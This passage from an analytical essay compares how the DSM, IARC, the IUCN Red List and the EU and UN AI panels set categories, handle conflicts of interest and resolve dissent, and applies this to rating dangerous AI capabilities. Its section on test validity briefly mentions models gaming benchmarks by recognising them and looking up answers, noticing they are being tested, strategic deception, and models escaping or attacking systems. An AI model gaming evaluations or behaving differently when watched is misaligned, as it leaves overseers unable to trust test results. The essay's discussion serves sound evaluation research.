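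Thomas Insel, then director of the US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH), accepted this but thought it was far too little. In The Health Care Blog's *Transforming Diagnosis* (2013), published weeks before DSM-5, Insel called the manual "at best, a dictionary" and compared its method to sorting heart patients by their type of chest pain. He said NIMH would move its research away from DSM categories towards its own Research Domain Criteria (RDoC). Researchers using RDoC study functions such as fear, reward or memory across disorders, and look for the brain circuits and genes involved.

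Insel's best argument was that judging biological tests by DSM diagnoses is circular. Researchers had been rejecting possible tests because they did not match the diagnoses. But if the diagnoses are wrong, researchers would also reject a test that tracked the real illness. Insel compared this to giving up on electrocardiograms because many people with chest pain have normal ones.

Within days, NIMH and the APA issued a joint statement calling the two systems "complementary, not competing" (Psychiatric News, 2013). Clinicians still diagnose with the DSM, and RDoC remains a research programme. RDoC has validity problems too. *A data-driven latent variable approach to validating the research domain criteria framework* (2025) found that a revised set of domains fitted brain-imaging data better than the existing ones. According to an APA committee, Alzheimer's disease is the only recent case in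 which biological tests have become accurate enough for routine psychiatric diagnosis. Insel was right that the categories are weak, but thirteen years later nobody has a replacement that clinicians could use.

### When is grief an illness?

Other critics worry less about biology than about diagnosing healthy people. From 1980 until 2013, the DSM had a "bereavement exclusion" for depression. Under its last version, a clinician would not diagnose depression in someone who had lost a loved one unless the symptoms lasted more than two months or included serious signs such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis, a morbid preoccupation with worthlessness, or a marked inability to function (Kavan and Barone, 2014, *Grief and Major Depression*).

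DSM-5 dropped the bereavement exclusion, so a woman whose husband died three weeks ago can now qualify for a diagnosis of major depression if she is sad, tired, sleepless, eating little and unable to concentrate. Under the old rule, these symptoms counted as grief.

*The removal of the bereavement exclusion in the DSM-5* (Iglewicz, Seay and colleagues, 2013) notes that no other misfortune had blocked the diagnosis. If the woman's husband had left her instead of dying, she would have qualified under both rules. The psychiatrist Ronald Pies adds that bereavement does not "immunize" anyone against depression and often triggers it.

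Critics replied that the change would turn ordinary grief into a disease and lead doctors to prescribe more antidepressants. One of them was Allen Frances, who had led the work on DSM-IV. *Toward psychiatry as a ‘human’ science of mind* reports that he accused the new manual of confusing mourning with melancholia. Jerome Wakefield and Michael First re-examined the studies behind the change and, according to *Perception of depressive symptoms by the Sardinian public*, concluded that no scientific evidence supported diagnosing depression after two weeks of grief.

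The old rule was inconsistent, but the APA could have fixed that by extending the exclusion from bereavement to divorce, redundancy and other losses instead of scrapping it. Wakefield had argued for something like this because a normal reaction to a terrible event is different from a fault in the mind. No study of symptoms can settle which fix is right, because the choice depends on whether it is worse to miss depression in a widow or to medicate her for normal grief. The old rule already made exceptions for the most dangerous cases, which weakens the argument for scrapping it.

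In 2022 the APA added prolonged grief disorder to its manual, for grief that stays intense long after a death. Eisma (2023), in *Prolonged grief disorder in ICD-11 and DSM-5-TR*, identifies an "important gap" in the evidence that distinguishes the disorder from normal grief. The manual sets the minimum time since the death at twelve months, and Aftab writes that the APA reportedly chose a longer period than the research supported to avoid a public backlash.

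### The next DSM

In January 2026 an American Psychiatric Association (APA) committee that had been at work since 2024 published its plans for the DSM in five papers, which *APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM* (2026) summarises. An assessment would have four parts: the patient's circumstances and daily functioning; biological factors; the diagnosis itself, broad or specific, with its severity; and symptoms such as anxiety that occur in many disorders. A clinician who was sure that a patient was psychotic but not sure why could diagnose simply "psychosis". The biological part would be nearly empty at first, with room for tests as researchers prove them.

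The committee also proposed changing "Statistical" in the manual's title to "Scientific", and by May Psychiatric News' *Four Sessions Will Focus on the DSM in Progress* (2026) treated the new name as settled. The manual would become an online document that the APA updates continually, though the Alabama public radio station WBHM (2026) reported in January that there was no firm timetable.

In *Initial Strategy for the Future of DSM* (Oquendo et al., 2026), the committee accepts that the boundaries between disorders may be in the wrong places, which may be why the search for biological tests has gone so badly. It sees no solution ready for use. It also worries that doctors, patients and the public treat the categories as fixed facts about nature rather than as the best available descriptions.

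Their paper includes an odd case in which a test did confirm a category. Rett syndrome used to be in the DSM's autism section. When researchers found its genetic cause, the APA removed it from the manual, and some American insurers then stopped paying for treatment of the psychiatric symptoms. The children's condition had not changed and the science had improved, but their care got worse because payment depended on the DSM listing.

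Psychiatric Times' *Future DSM Plans Overlook Core Problem of Validity* (2026) objects that a new structure for the DSM does not make its diagnoses more valid. It recommends checking each diagnosis against symptom patterns, genetics, the course of the illness and biological markers, and trusting it when all four agree. Aftab more modestly proposes printing the quality of the evidence beside each diagnosis, which the APA could do now at little expense.

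### Do evaluators agree about the same AI model?

"Dangerous capability" is also a category that committees define. Nobody can find dangerousness by examining a model's internals, just as no surgeon can find depression by operating. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises OpenAI because the company derives its thresholds from accounts of how a capability could lead to severe harm, and only an internal group approves those accounts. By contrast, the DSM's drafters tested their definitions in field trials with outside clinicians.

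There is little published evidence on whether separate teams would give the same model the same rating. There is better evidence that outside teams often work under conditions in which agreement would mean little. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, little information about it and little time. The EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. The paper proposes three standard levels, from typing questions into a model with minimal information about it to full access to its inner workings with comprehensive documents. If one team has the first level and another has the third, their ratings may differ simply because one team could see more.

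Tests of whether assessors agree about an AI model could copy the design of the DSM trials. Giving assessors the same file on a model, as Regan and colleagues did with species, is like showing two psychiatrists a video of one interview, and it shows whether they interpret the same evidence differently. A harder test is to have each team examine its own copy of the model, as the DSM-5 clinicians did their own examinations of patients. This would also show whether one team can draw out abilities that another misses. Repeating the examination should be easier than in psychiatry, because a copy of a model does not get tired or remember the first interview.

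The results should be reported as kappas, which correct for chance agreement, instead of simple percentages. If 5 of 100 models are dangerous and two teams each flag 5 at random, they will agree on about 90 of the 100, nearly all of them harmless, even though neither team can tell which models are dangerous.

High agreement can also mislead. Ten laboratories that run the same automated test on the same model should get nearly the same score, which would show that the test is reliable but not that it measures danger.

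### Do the tests measure danger?

*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) separates three ways in which a test can fail. It may measure the wrong thing, as when a model recognises a benchmark and looks up the answers. The test conditions may be unlike real use. Or the results may be sound but not support the safety claim that a company bases on them. The paper also cites a figure of 9% for how often Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 remarked that it seemed to be in a test. This figure leaves out any times the model suspected a test without saying so. Psychiatric patients may also behave differently in front of a doctor, but the doctor can ask their family how they usually behave.

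OpenAI dealt with the first problem by rebuilding its hacking test for Astra from newer flaws. Other capabilities are harder to isolate. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) sets out a rubric that grades studies as reasonable, to be read with caution, or insufficient. To earn the top grade, a study must define what it measures and distinguish it from related concepts, for example strategic deception from sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Clinicians in the DSM trials similarly could not reliably tell mixed anxiety-depressive disorder apart from depression or anxiety.

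*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) recommends using several tests of the same ability and checking whether their results match one another and outcomes outside the test. These checks can conflict. *One Capability or Many* (2026) reports that structural and predictive tests of validity give conflicting results for benchmarks of economically useful work. For dangerous capabilities, prediction should count for more, because a regulator cares more about whether the scores warn of harm than whether they form a neat pattern.

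There is very little evidence that tests predict which AI models will cause harm. They failed to predict the Hugging Face break-in, but one failure can't establish an error rate. Developers could collect such cases systematically, recording what each model's tests had predicted before it escaped, attacked something or helped a criminal.

Insel's warning about circularity applies here. The easiest way to check a new danger test is to compare its results with companies' existing ratings, but a test that detected something the companies had overlooked would then look bad. An authority should instead compare both the ratings and the test results with something independent, such as what happens when skilled outsiders try to use the model for the harmful task under controlled conditions.

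It could also adopt Aftab's proposal to publish the quality of the evidence beside each category, so that readers would trust the exploratory tiers for loss of control less than those for hacking.

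## Who should be allowed to judge?

Experts who share a bias tend to reach the same conclusions, so their agreement does not show that they are impartial. Classification bodies therefore restrict who may judge, mainly through rules on conflicts of interest. A conflict of interest is a financial, professional or other stake that could bias an expert's judgement, or reasonably appear to. The rules are hard to write because the people who know most about a chemical, a drug or an AI model have often worked for the company that makes it.

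### Five roles in Lyon

IARC wants those people's knowledge but does not let them decide. It gives everyone at a meeting one of five roles:

| Role | Who has it | May draft? | May decide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working Group member | Scientists without conflicts of interest | Yes | Yes |
| Invited specialist | Experts with useful knowledge and a conflict of interest | Not on cancer data | No |
| Representative | Staff of national and international health agencies | No | No |
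| Observer | Scientists from interested organisations, including companies | No | No |
| Secretariat | IARC staff | Some supporting text | No |

Invited specialists can join the discussion, but they can't chair a meeting or a subgroup. IARC's *List of Participants* (2019), for a meeting on future priorities, includes a specialist from a consultancy that had done research for the American Beverage Association. When 21 advisers met in November 2018 to revise the Preamble, 28 people without a say in the outcome also attended: two specialists, seven representatives, three observers and 16 staff, according to IARC (2019) and the group's own report.

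IARC posts the names of likely Working Group members about two months before a meeting, so that anyone who knows of an undisclosed conflict of interest can report it. Members serve as individuals, even if a government employs them. IARC's *List of Participants* (2018) also asks outsiders not to lobby participants or offer them favours, and warns that IARC will publicize any attempt.

In IARC's *Report of the Advisory Group to Recommend an Update to the Preamble* (2019), the 2018 advisers added a rule that members may not take paid work related to the topic, such as testifying as an expert witness, from the end of the meeting until the final monograph is published. The PFOA group had to wait about fifteen months. Lawyers suing a manufacturer may pay well for someone who helped classify its product, so money can push an expert towards a finding of danger as well as away from one. This concern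 also came up in the dispute over the weedkiller glyphosate.

Scientists also have a stake in their own research. Someone who has spent ten years on a study of PFOA will find it hard to call that study weak. IARC does not exclude such people, since they are often the top experts, but under its 2019 Preamble they may not lead the discussion of their own studies. This rule does less to limit the influence of a member who has argued for years that a chemical is dangerous or harmless, because that member can still help choose the category.

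Chemical makers think IARC's rules go too far. The American Chemistry Council's *The Revised IARC Monographs Preamble Fails to Meet Current Scientific Benchmarks* objects that IARC allows experts who don't work at universities or research institutes to take part only as observers, as if their affiliation were itself a bias. It adds that studies by governments and charities may be biased too, and that scientists may want recognition or may show "white hat bias" by distorting their findings for a cause they think is good.

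The council represents companies that can lose a lot of money when IARC classifies a chemical, but it is right that academics have motives of their own. It is also right about industry's expertise, since a manufacturer's scientists may know better than anyone how workers handle a chemical. But IARC does hear from industry. Companies can submit published studies and send observers, and their scientists can sometimes attend as specialists. These scientists can't vote, and one can defend that rule without thinking they are bad at science, because other people can check their arguments but can't check whether they voted honestly.

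### Who paid the psychiatrists?

The APA has been more lenient, and the results can be seen in Open Payments, a US government database. Since 2014 it has published what drug and device makers give to physicians, from lunches to research grants. The companies must report these payments, so researchers do not depend on what physicians choose to declare.

Davis, Diianni and colleagues used the Open Payments database to look up the people behind the current manual (*Undisclosed financial conflicts of interest in DSM-5-TR*, *BMJ*, 2024). Of the 168 panel and task force members they identified, 92 were physicians based in the United States and so covered by the database. Between 2016 and 2019, 55 of those 92 (60%) received money or benefits from industry, worth $14.24 million in total.

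A few people received most of this. Totals for individual physicians ranged from just under $14 to $2.7 million, according to The Hospitalist. The 12 people who worked on movement disorders caused by medication received $8.4 million between them, about 60% of the total, according to The Transmitter's *Physicians who oversaw diagnostic manual’s revision had pharma funding*.

The kind of payment matters as well. Of the 55 physicians, 91% had accepted food or drink, 69% travel and 69% consulting fees. About 70% of the money was for research, some of which may have funded clinical trials rather than gone to the physicians themselves. Nineteen people shared $1.8 million for other services, such as giving talks. Bernard Lo, a medical ethicist, told The Hospitalist that members of drug company speakers' bureaus are "basically salespeople" and should not sit on any body that writes guidelines.

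Every panel had at least one member with industry ties, and on six panels more than 70% of members had them. Lisa Cosgrove, who led the study, says the ties were most common on panels for conditions where drugs are the first treatment. Companies might produce this pattern by buying influence, or by hiring the people who know most about their drugs.

The study's database does not cover the other 76 contributors, who were not physicians or worked outside the United States, and some of its amounts may be imprecise. The study period ends in 2019, the year the revision began, so the figures leave out anything members received while writing most of it. Above all, the figures can't show whether money changed the manual. Cosgrove points out that the APA published neither transcripts of the panels' meetings nor the panels' reasoning, so outsiders can't check.

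The share of contributors with ties has changed little between editions. In 2006 Cosgrove and colleagues reported that 56% of the people who had worked on DSM-IV, the 1994 edition, had ties, and the shares for DSM-5 and its revision were similar to each other. These comparisons are rough because the DSM-5 study relied on what members declared, and the APA's disclosure policy for that edition left out research funding, the largest item in the study of the revision.

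The APA replied that nobody with more than $5,000 in industry income could make the decisions on DSM-5-TR. The database supports this for the task force, where only two of the six US physicians had received anything. BMJ Group puts their totals at $196.02 and $792.67. Everyone else had to declare their interests to the APA. A committee reviewed the declarations, and text by anyone with a worrying interest went through an extra check. The APA says it deleted anything that might have given a company a commercial advantage.

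But the APA did not publish the declarations, although it had published them for DSM-5. This is hard to defend, since the APA's own journals routinely publish their authors' interests. Declarations are also easy to check. Brian Piper, a researcher on the *BMJ* study, says in *Ethics Concerns over Undisclosed Conflicts in Psychiatric Guidelines* that some people under-report their interests and that looking up a physician in the database takes less than two minutes.

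Alan Schatzberg, who edited the chapter on medication-induced movement disorders, told The Transmitter that the APA could hardly have found enough experts without industry ties. Cosgrove calls this argument "spurious" and says every medical field has hundreds of experts without such ties. The study found 37 physicians with no recorded payments, so such experts exist, though perhaps not in every specialty. For specialties where none are available, Davis and colleagues propose that experts with ties could advise the panels but not decide on new disorders or revisions, which is very close to IARC's role of invited specialist.

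### Attachment to a diagnosis

Allen Frances, the critic of the DSM's change on grief, accepts that money may influence some people but considers it "a much smaller problem" than specialists' attachment to their own subject. He thinks people who have spent their careers on a diagnosis will always want to expand it and treat more patients. For example, a researcher who has studied prolonged grief for twenty years may sincerely see it in many people whom a family doctor would simply call sad.

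Frances offers no figures for this claim, and they would be hard to get because no database records what people care about. The claim is still plausible, and it explains why strict rules on money might not have made the DSM's categories much narrower.

Frances would give the final say to a "neutral board" from many fields, with specialists as advisers. The board would include many primary care doctors, who, according to Frances, write 80% of American prescriptions for psychiatric drugs. Its members might miss points that are obvious to a specialist, but they would see how a definition works in a ten-minute appointment, and their careers would not depend on any one diagnosis.

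### Where do AI experts come from?

Independent experts are harder to find for AI because companies control the systems that experts need to study. A university toxicologist can buy PFOA and feed it to rats, but nobody outside OpenAI could test Astra before its release without OpenAI's permission. Charnock and colleagues found that even invited evaluators often get little access and little time. Researchers can't build a comparable model to study instead. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN’s Vision Entrenches It* reports that the UN's scientific panel on AI considers advanced AI increasingly beyond the reach of individual states, which have far more money than universities.

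Zenner (2025), an adviser in the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, concludes in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* that the EU should accept some panel members with ties to industry. The best experts often have such ties, Zenner writes, through research grants, policy work or contracts to attack models in search of weaknesses. Zenner considers this acceptable if enough other members have no ties and the panel is "impartial as a group".

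The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) takes the opposite view in *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024), a letter to the European Commission. It argues that AI companies have spent years funding academics and think tanks to influence regulators indirectly. The AI Act tells the AI Office to manage conflicts of interest among the panel's experts, but the ICCL quotes a former head of the US workplace safety agency, who said that a conflict "cannot be managed. It must be eliminated." The ICCL also warns that AI companies could overturn decisions in court if the panel were not impartial, and cites a March 2024 pharmaceutical case in which such a challenge succeeded.

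The legal warning should be taken seriously because a company facing an expensive designation will look for any weakness in it. But the ICCL's two main claims are hard to reconcile. If AI companies have captured academia so thoroughly, the Commission should struggle to find 60 independent academics, yet the ICCL says in its letter that this will not be difficult. National quotas shrink the pool further. At least 48 of the 60 members must come from the EU or its close partners, and each country with a suitable candidate is supposed to get at least one seat.

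### The EU panel's rules

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) bars members of the Scientific Panel, during their two-year term, from working for a provider of AI systems or general-purpose models and from having a contract with one that could affect their independence.

They must also declare their interests on a form that came with the European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025). It covers:

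- jobs, consulting, unpaid posts and advisory roles in the past five years
- research support in the same period, including support for the applicant's institution
- current investments above €10,000 in any one company, or with at least 5% of its votes
- patents and other intellectual property that the panel's work could affect
- expert testimony, and posts in which the applicant defended an opinion on the subject
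- relevant interests of a spouse, parent or child.

Commission officials decide whether a declared interest amounts to a conflict. If it does, they can reject the applicant or appoint them with restrictions, such as staying out of drafting an opinion or abstaining from certain votes. The Commission publishes members' declarations but asks search engines not to list them.

This is a stronger system than the APA's. It covers research money and some of the intellectual attachments that worry Frances. Its main weakness is that the ban applies only to current jobs and contracts. An engineer could leave an AI company a week before applying and would only have to declare the old job. AI companies also pay staff partly in shares, which a former employee may keep for years. The regulation doesn't require anyone to sell them. Shares in one company could also bias a member's view of its rivals, since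 a "dangerous" label on OpenAI's model might help Anthropic.

### The panel's ties in practice

Most of the panel's 60 members work in universities, and the others work in the public sector, independent research or civil society, according to the European Commission. Some have past links to AI companies. Miles Brundage worked on policy at OpenAI until 2024, and Jacob Hilton was a researcher there. Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research, which has tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before their release. The rules allow past jobs, and they ban only contracts that experts hold personally, so an employer's contract has to be declared but is not banned. These members probably understand the companies' tests better than most lifelong academics do, but readers of the panel's opinions should still know where they have worked.

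Some members also have links outside industry. Five, including the chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, work or used to work at one research centre, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, according to the University of Cambridge. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, also sits on the EU panel and co-chairs the UN panel. Neither link is improper, but people who work together tend to share assumptions. If all three bodies called a capability dangerous, a government should not count that as three independent opinions.

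A few members with ties could not force through a qualified alert, which needs at least 31 votes if all 60 seats are filled, but they could have much more influence over the text. The Commission may appoint one lead author, or rapporteur, and two contributors for a task, so three people may write what the other 57 respond to. The Commission has to consider conflicts of interest when it chooses these three, and strictness probably matters most in that choice.

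### The UN panel and the safety funders

The UN's panel has looser rules. Its members include people from the private sector, according to the United Nations' *Panel Members* page. One of them is Joelle Barral, a senior research director at Google DeepMind, as Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026) reported. The EU's rules would exclude anyone in that position. A company employee is less of a problem on the UN's panel because it does not classify models, but its reports may still shape what governments regard as dangerous.

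Governments left much of the UN AI panel's procedure undefined because they could not agree on it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. By contrast, a meeting of all member states decides the UN climate panel's rules on conflicts of interest. Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI’s Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* reaches the conclusion in its title because the report names the donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts they gave.

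In September 2026, Ahmed reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the UN's AI panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Such overlaps are common in AI. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, for example, was an early investor in Anthropic and also funds research on AI safety.

A tie of this kind could bias an expert in either direction. A researcher with a grant from an Anthropic investor might go easy on the company. But researchers whose grants depend on AI being dangerous might be too quick to call a model dangerous, much as Frances's specialists are too quick to diagnose the disorder they study. A grant is usually a weaker tie than a salary, because the donor may not care about any particular model. Experts should still declare it, and the EU's form covers support from non-profit organisations.

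Nobody can say how common financial ties to developers are among AI experts, because AI has no equivalent of Open Payments, the US database of payments from drug and device companies to doctors. The AI Office checks applicants' declarations against public information such as their publications, but a consulting fee or a gift of shares may leave no public trace. Legislators could require large AI developers to report what they give to outside researchers, including shares, free computing and early access to models. Researchers could then check AI experts' declarations against those reports. *Undisclosed financial conflicts of interest among physician-authors in leading US psychiatry journals* (Gesel, Baraldi and colleagues, 2025) did a similar check in psychiatry.

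The organisations that test models need similar scrutiny. In July 2026 the AI Office proposed scoring outside evaluators on their skills and on their financial and managerial independence from the developer. A score is more informative than a pass or fail because it can reflect whether an evaluator gets 5% or 80% of its income from a developer. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports that experts from 19 organisations discussed the plan. The Commission had selected participants partly for their experience in testing models, so some of the organisations that would be scored helped to shape the system.

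### Exclusion, disclosure, or a voice without a vote

| Body | Whom the rules exclude | Are declarations public? | What experts with ties may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| IARC | Anyone with a conflict of interest | Yes | Advise or observe, without a vote |
| DSM-5-TR | Decision-makers with over $5,000 from industry | No | Write text, subject to extra review |
| EU panel | Current employees and contractors of AI providers | Yes | Serve as members, with restrictions if needed |
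| UN panel | Not company employees | Unclear | Serve as members |

Excluding everyone with ties to industry gives a company the fewest grounds to challenge a decision in court, but it could leave an AI panel short of people who have seen how the newest models behave. Requiring members to disclose their ties keeps those people on the panel and takes little effort. However, a reader who learns that a member once had a grant from Google can't tell whether it affected the member's judgement. Disclosure is most useful when someone can act on it, for example by removing the member from a case about Google.

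Letting a developer's staff speak but not vote suits AI well, because they know how they ran their tests and which ones they left out. But if only the company has tested a model thoroughly, the voting members may have little other evidence, and the company's engineers can steer the decision by choosing what to mention. The voting members therefore need their own access to the model, or at least results from testers the company does not pay.

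*Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) combines these remedies, drawing on bodies that deal with nuclear weapons, aviation and the climate. A committee of 15 to 20 experts without direct ties to industry or government would write the main report. Four working groups of the same size would support it, each with at most three experts from industry. Companies and civil society would each have an advisory council. The full paper, *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), recommends that the industry council include small firms as well as large developers.

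That part of the plan is meant to make the science rigorous. A council of 40 states would approve the report to make the science legitimate in the eyes of governments. If the council could not reach consensus, a two-thirds majority would be enough. The same majority could change the wording, and states could record their dissent in footnotes.

The limit of three is sensible because three people can explain how a company works but can't outvote twelve others. Letting governments change the wording would be a mistake for a body that classifies models, because governments also have conflicts of interest. A state that hosts a large AI company might trade its vote on another matter for a softer finding. Footnotes would let the state object without changing the experts' conclusions.

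The limit on industry members would not address bias from attachment to an idea. Many AI experts have said in public for years that advanced AI could be catastrophic, or that such fears are overblown, and a designation would embarrass one side or the other. A panel can't exclude everyone with an opinion, but it could adapt IARC's rule on authors so that the people who designed a test do not lead the discussion of its results. It could also give some votes to people outside AI, such as statisticians or air-accident investigators. The AI specialists would then have to persuade colleagues with no reputation at stake, much as IARC's animal experts have to persuade its epidemiologists.

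## How do the bodies handle dissent and appeals?

Even a well-chosen panel will sometimes split, and outsiders may think the majority is wrong. A classification body therefore needs ways to reach a decision when its members disagree and to correct its mistakes.

### A minority view at IARC

IARC's Working Groups try to reach consensus, which IARC defines as broad agreement but "not necessarily unanimity". If it is unclear what most members think, the chair may poll them. IARC keeps drafts private because it believes they would mislead readers about what the group concluded. Outsiders therefore learn about a disagreement only if the final text mentions it.

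In May 2011 a Working Group split over the radio waves from mobile phones. Most members graded the human evidence as limited, because some studies had linked heavy phone use to glioma, a brain tumour. A few members thought the evidence inadequate. They pointed out that the two main sets of results were inconsistent, that a large Danish study had found no increase in tumours, and that glioma had not become more common as phones spread. The animal evidence was limited and the mechanistic evidence weak, so the category depended on the human evidence. The majority's grade put the radio waves in Group 2B instead of Group 3, where a grade of inadequate would have put them.

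IARC published the minority's reasons along with the result. Its rules at the time called for a summary of any significant alternative interpretation and an indication of how much support it had. This helped readers see what the members disagreed about and which new studies might settle it. But "a few members" is a vague description of the minority's support. IARC could publish the count without the names. Readers would then know how close the decision was, and no member would be exposed to pressure.

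A company that disagrees with a Working Group's conclusion cannot appeal within IARC. It can nominate the agent for another evaluation, and IARC may agree if there is new evidence. A new group would then consider both the old and new evidence, but this could take years.

### How homosexuality left the DSM

The most famous dispute over a psychiatric category, about whether homosexuality is a disorder, ended in a vote. The first DSM (1952) listed homosexuality as a "sociopathic personality disturbance", and the second (1968) listed it as a "sexual deviation". Drescher (2015) explains in *Out of DSM* that psychiatrists had drawn their conclusions mainly from patients who sought treatment. In the 1950s, the psychologist Evelyn Hooker compared 30 gay men with 30 heterosexual men, none of them psychiatric patients, and found no more signs of disturbance in the gay men.

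American psychiatrists mostly ignored such research until gay activists disrupted the APA's annual meetings in 1970 and 1971. They then won places on the programme. In 1972 a gay psychiatrist, John Fryer, spoke at the meeting in disguise as "Dr. H Anonymous", because being recognised could have damaged his career.

Robert Spitzer, who later led the work on DSM-III, argued in the American Psychiatric Association's *Homosexuality and Sexual Orientation Disturbance* (1973) that a condition is a psychiatric disorder only if it regularly causes distress or impairs social functioning. Many gay people were content and functioned well, so he concluded that homosexuality did not qualify. He added that if falling short of what society considers optimal were enough, the manual would also have to list celibacy, racism and vegetarianism.

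Accounts differ on how the proposal got through the APA. According to Drescher, the committee responsible for the manual's categories agreed with Spitzer. But Zachar and Kendler (2012) write in *The removal of pluto from the class of planets* that Spitzer expected to lose in that committee, bypassed it and won over three other committees. The APA's board of trustees voted to remove the diagnosis on 15 December 1973.

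Opponents of the board's decision, many of them psychoanalysts, collected 234 signatures and used a rule meant for procedural questions to force a referendum of the members. The APA announced the result on 8 April 1974 (New York Times, 1974). The decision won 58% of the ballots, with 5,854 votes for, 3,810 against and 367 abstentions. *8 Psychiatrists Are Seeking New Vote on Homosexuality as Mental Illness* (Kihss, 1974) reports 17,910 eligible voters. Turnout was therefore about 56%, not the 25% that opponents later claimed.

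The dissenters had a better complaint about the campaign. The APA's leaders had signed a letter urging members to support the board. Eight psychiatrists demanded a new vote, saying that a gay rights organisation had conceived and paid for the letter.

The new category was also a compromise. The APA replaced homosexuality with "sexual orientation disturbance", which applied to gay people who were distressed by their orientation or wanted to change it. A successor to that diagnosis stayed in the manual until 1987. Critics asked whether short people who were unhappy about their height also had a mental disorder.

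### Does a vote discredit the category?

Drescher points out that opponents of the change had asked for the referendum themselves, though they have often said that science cannot be decided by a vote. Zachar and Kendler find the same pattern in the International Astronomical Union's 2006 vote to stop calling Pluto a planet. Pluto's defenders had accepted a vote while the proposed definition still included Pluto. After they lost, they complained that only a few hundred of the union's 9,000 members had still been at the conference.

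The slogan is right about questions of fact. Hooker's study was the proper way to find out whether gay men were more disturbed than other men, and a ballot could not have determined that. But somebody has to decide whether a condition that causes neither distress nor impairment should count as an illness, because no study can show that. The vote made this value judgement visible. The APA's opposite choice in 1952 drew less notice but was no more scientific.

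A referendum was still a poor way to make that judgement. If 1,023 of the board's supporters had switched sides, the board would have lost on the same evidence. Nobody checked whether the voters had read the research. Zachar and Kendler would leave such disputes open where possible and otherwise let recognised experts decide after consulting widely. Astronomers could have left Pluto's status open for years with little harm. Psychiatrists were less free to wait, because insurers needed diagnostic codes and employers and officials were using the diagnosis to deny gay people their rights.

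An AI panel would be closer to the psychiatrists' position, since a company wants to know whether it may release its model. The panel should vote separately on what the model can do and on whether that ability belongs in the top category, and publish both counts. Critics could then tell whether members disagreed about the evidence or about how much danger to accept.

### Petitioning the Red List

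IUCN, unlike IARC, has a formal appeals process. Anyone may challenge a species' current category, but only on the basis of the Red List's published criteria and the listing's supporting documents. The procedure published by IUCN (2016) rules out changes for political, emotional or economic reasons. A timber company can argue that a tree has declined by 40% rather than 50%, but not that the listing will cost jobs.

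The challenger must first discuss the matter with the assessors. If they cannot agree, each side submits a case of up to eight pages, reads the other's and may add a one-page reply. The Standards and Petitions Committee can send both cases to outside reviewers, whose comments IUCN later publishes without naming them. The committee then issues a ruling and explains its reasons. IUCN says the ruling is binding.

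Several rules discourage abuse. If the petitioner misses the deadline for submitting a case, the petition lapses, and if the assessors miss it, the petition goes ahead without their case, so neither side can win by stalling. A second petition on the same species must contain new information. IUCN's leaders and staff may not intervene in the substance of a petition.

The 2016 timetable allowed thirteen and a half months from petition to ruling, and IUCN's *What's New* reports that the organisation updated the procedure in June 2024. The committee had seven members in 2023 and ruled on only one petition that year, according to its IUCN annual report. The committee also writes the guidelines that assessors follow. This helps keep its rulings consistent, but a petitioner who thinks the guidelines are wrong has to convince the people who wrote them.

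### The long-tailed macaque

The long-tailed macaque lives across much of South-East Asia, often close to people, and laboratories use it to test drugs and vaccines. In March 2022, the IUCN moved it from Vulnerable to Endangered, based on a projection that its population would fall by at least half over three generations.

The National Association for Biomedical Research (NABR), an American lobby group, sent IUCN a draft petition in June 2023. According to Mongabay, NABR's board includes an executive of Charles River Laboratories, which buys macaques from Cambodia and Vietnam. Talks with the assessors failed, and NABR filed a formal petition that September and a longer version in February 2024.

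NABR's *Petition Challenging the Red-List Status of Long-tailed Macaque* (2024) challenged the assessment on several points, including the length of a generation. The assessors had used 13.9 years, a figure that depended on the age of a single captive male, 38.5. NABR used data from wild monkeys and calculated about nine years. The Red List measures decline over three generations, so a shorter generation means a smaller measured decline. A steady decline that reaches 50% in 42 years reaches only about 37% in 27, which would make the macaque Vulnerable. NABR disputed that the species was declining at all, so it wanted the macaque listed as Least Concern until independent scientists had reassessed it.

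Another dispute concerned population counts made at a wildlife sanctuary in Cambodia between 2010 and 2020. The assessors compared the first count with the last and reported a 50% decline. NABR objected that this ignored the counts in between, including a high one in 2018, and that the researchers who collected the data had called the population stable.

The committee accepted much of this in its ruling, published by IUCN (2024) on 24 June 2024. It set the generation length at ten years and rejected the comparison of the first and last counts. A line fitted to all the counts showed a decline of just under 30% in ten years. But a population that shrinks at that rate loses more than 60% in thirty years, or three of the corrected generations, so NABR's case failed even with the shorter generation length.

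The committee also disagreed with NABR about what "stable" meant. The Cambodian researchers had repeatedly resampled their data, and 71% of the samples showed a decline. They required 95% to conclude that the population was declining, so they called it stable. Scientists use such a strict standard mainly to avoid reporting an effect that isn't there, and it does much less to keep them from missing a real one. The committee considered 71% sufficient for a precautionary list.

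This reasoning is sound for one sanctuary, but the macaque lives in at least eleven countries. The committee argued that declines elsewhere were probably at least as large, because the sanctuary was unusually well protected. That is plausible, but counts from other countries would have been stronger evidence. NABR also argued that macaques thrive in farmland and towns. The committee replied that these habitats expose them to disease, capture and conflict with people, and accepted that the uncertainty was substantial.

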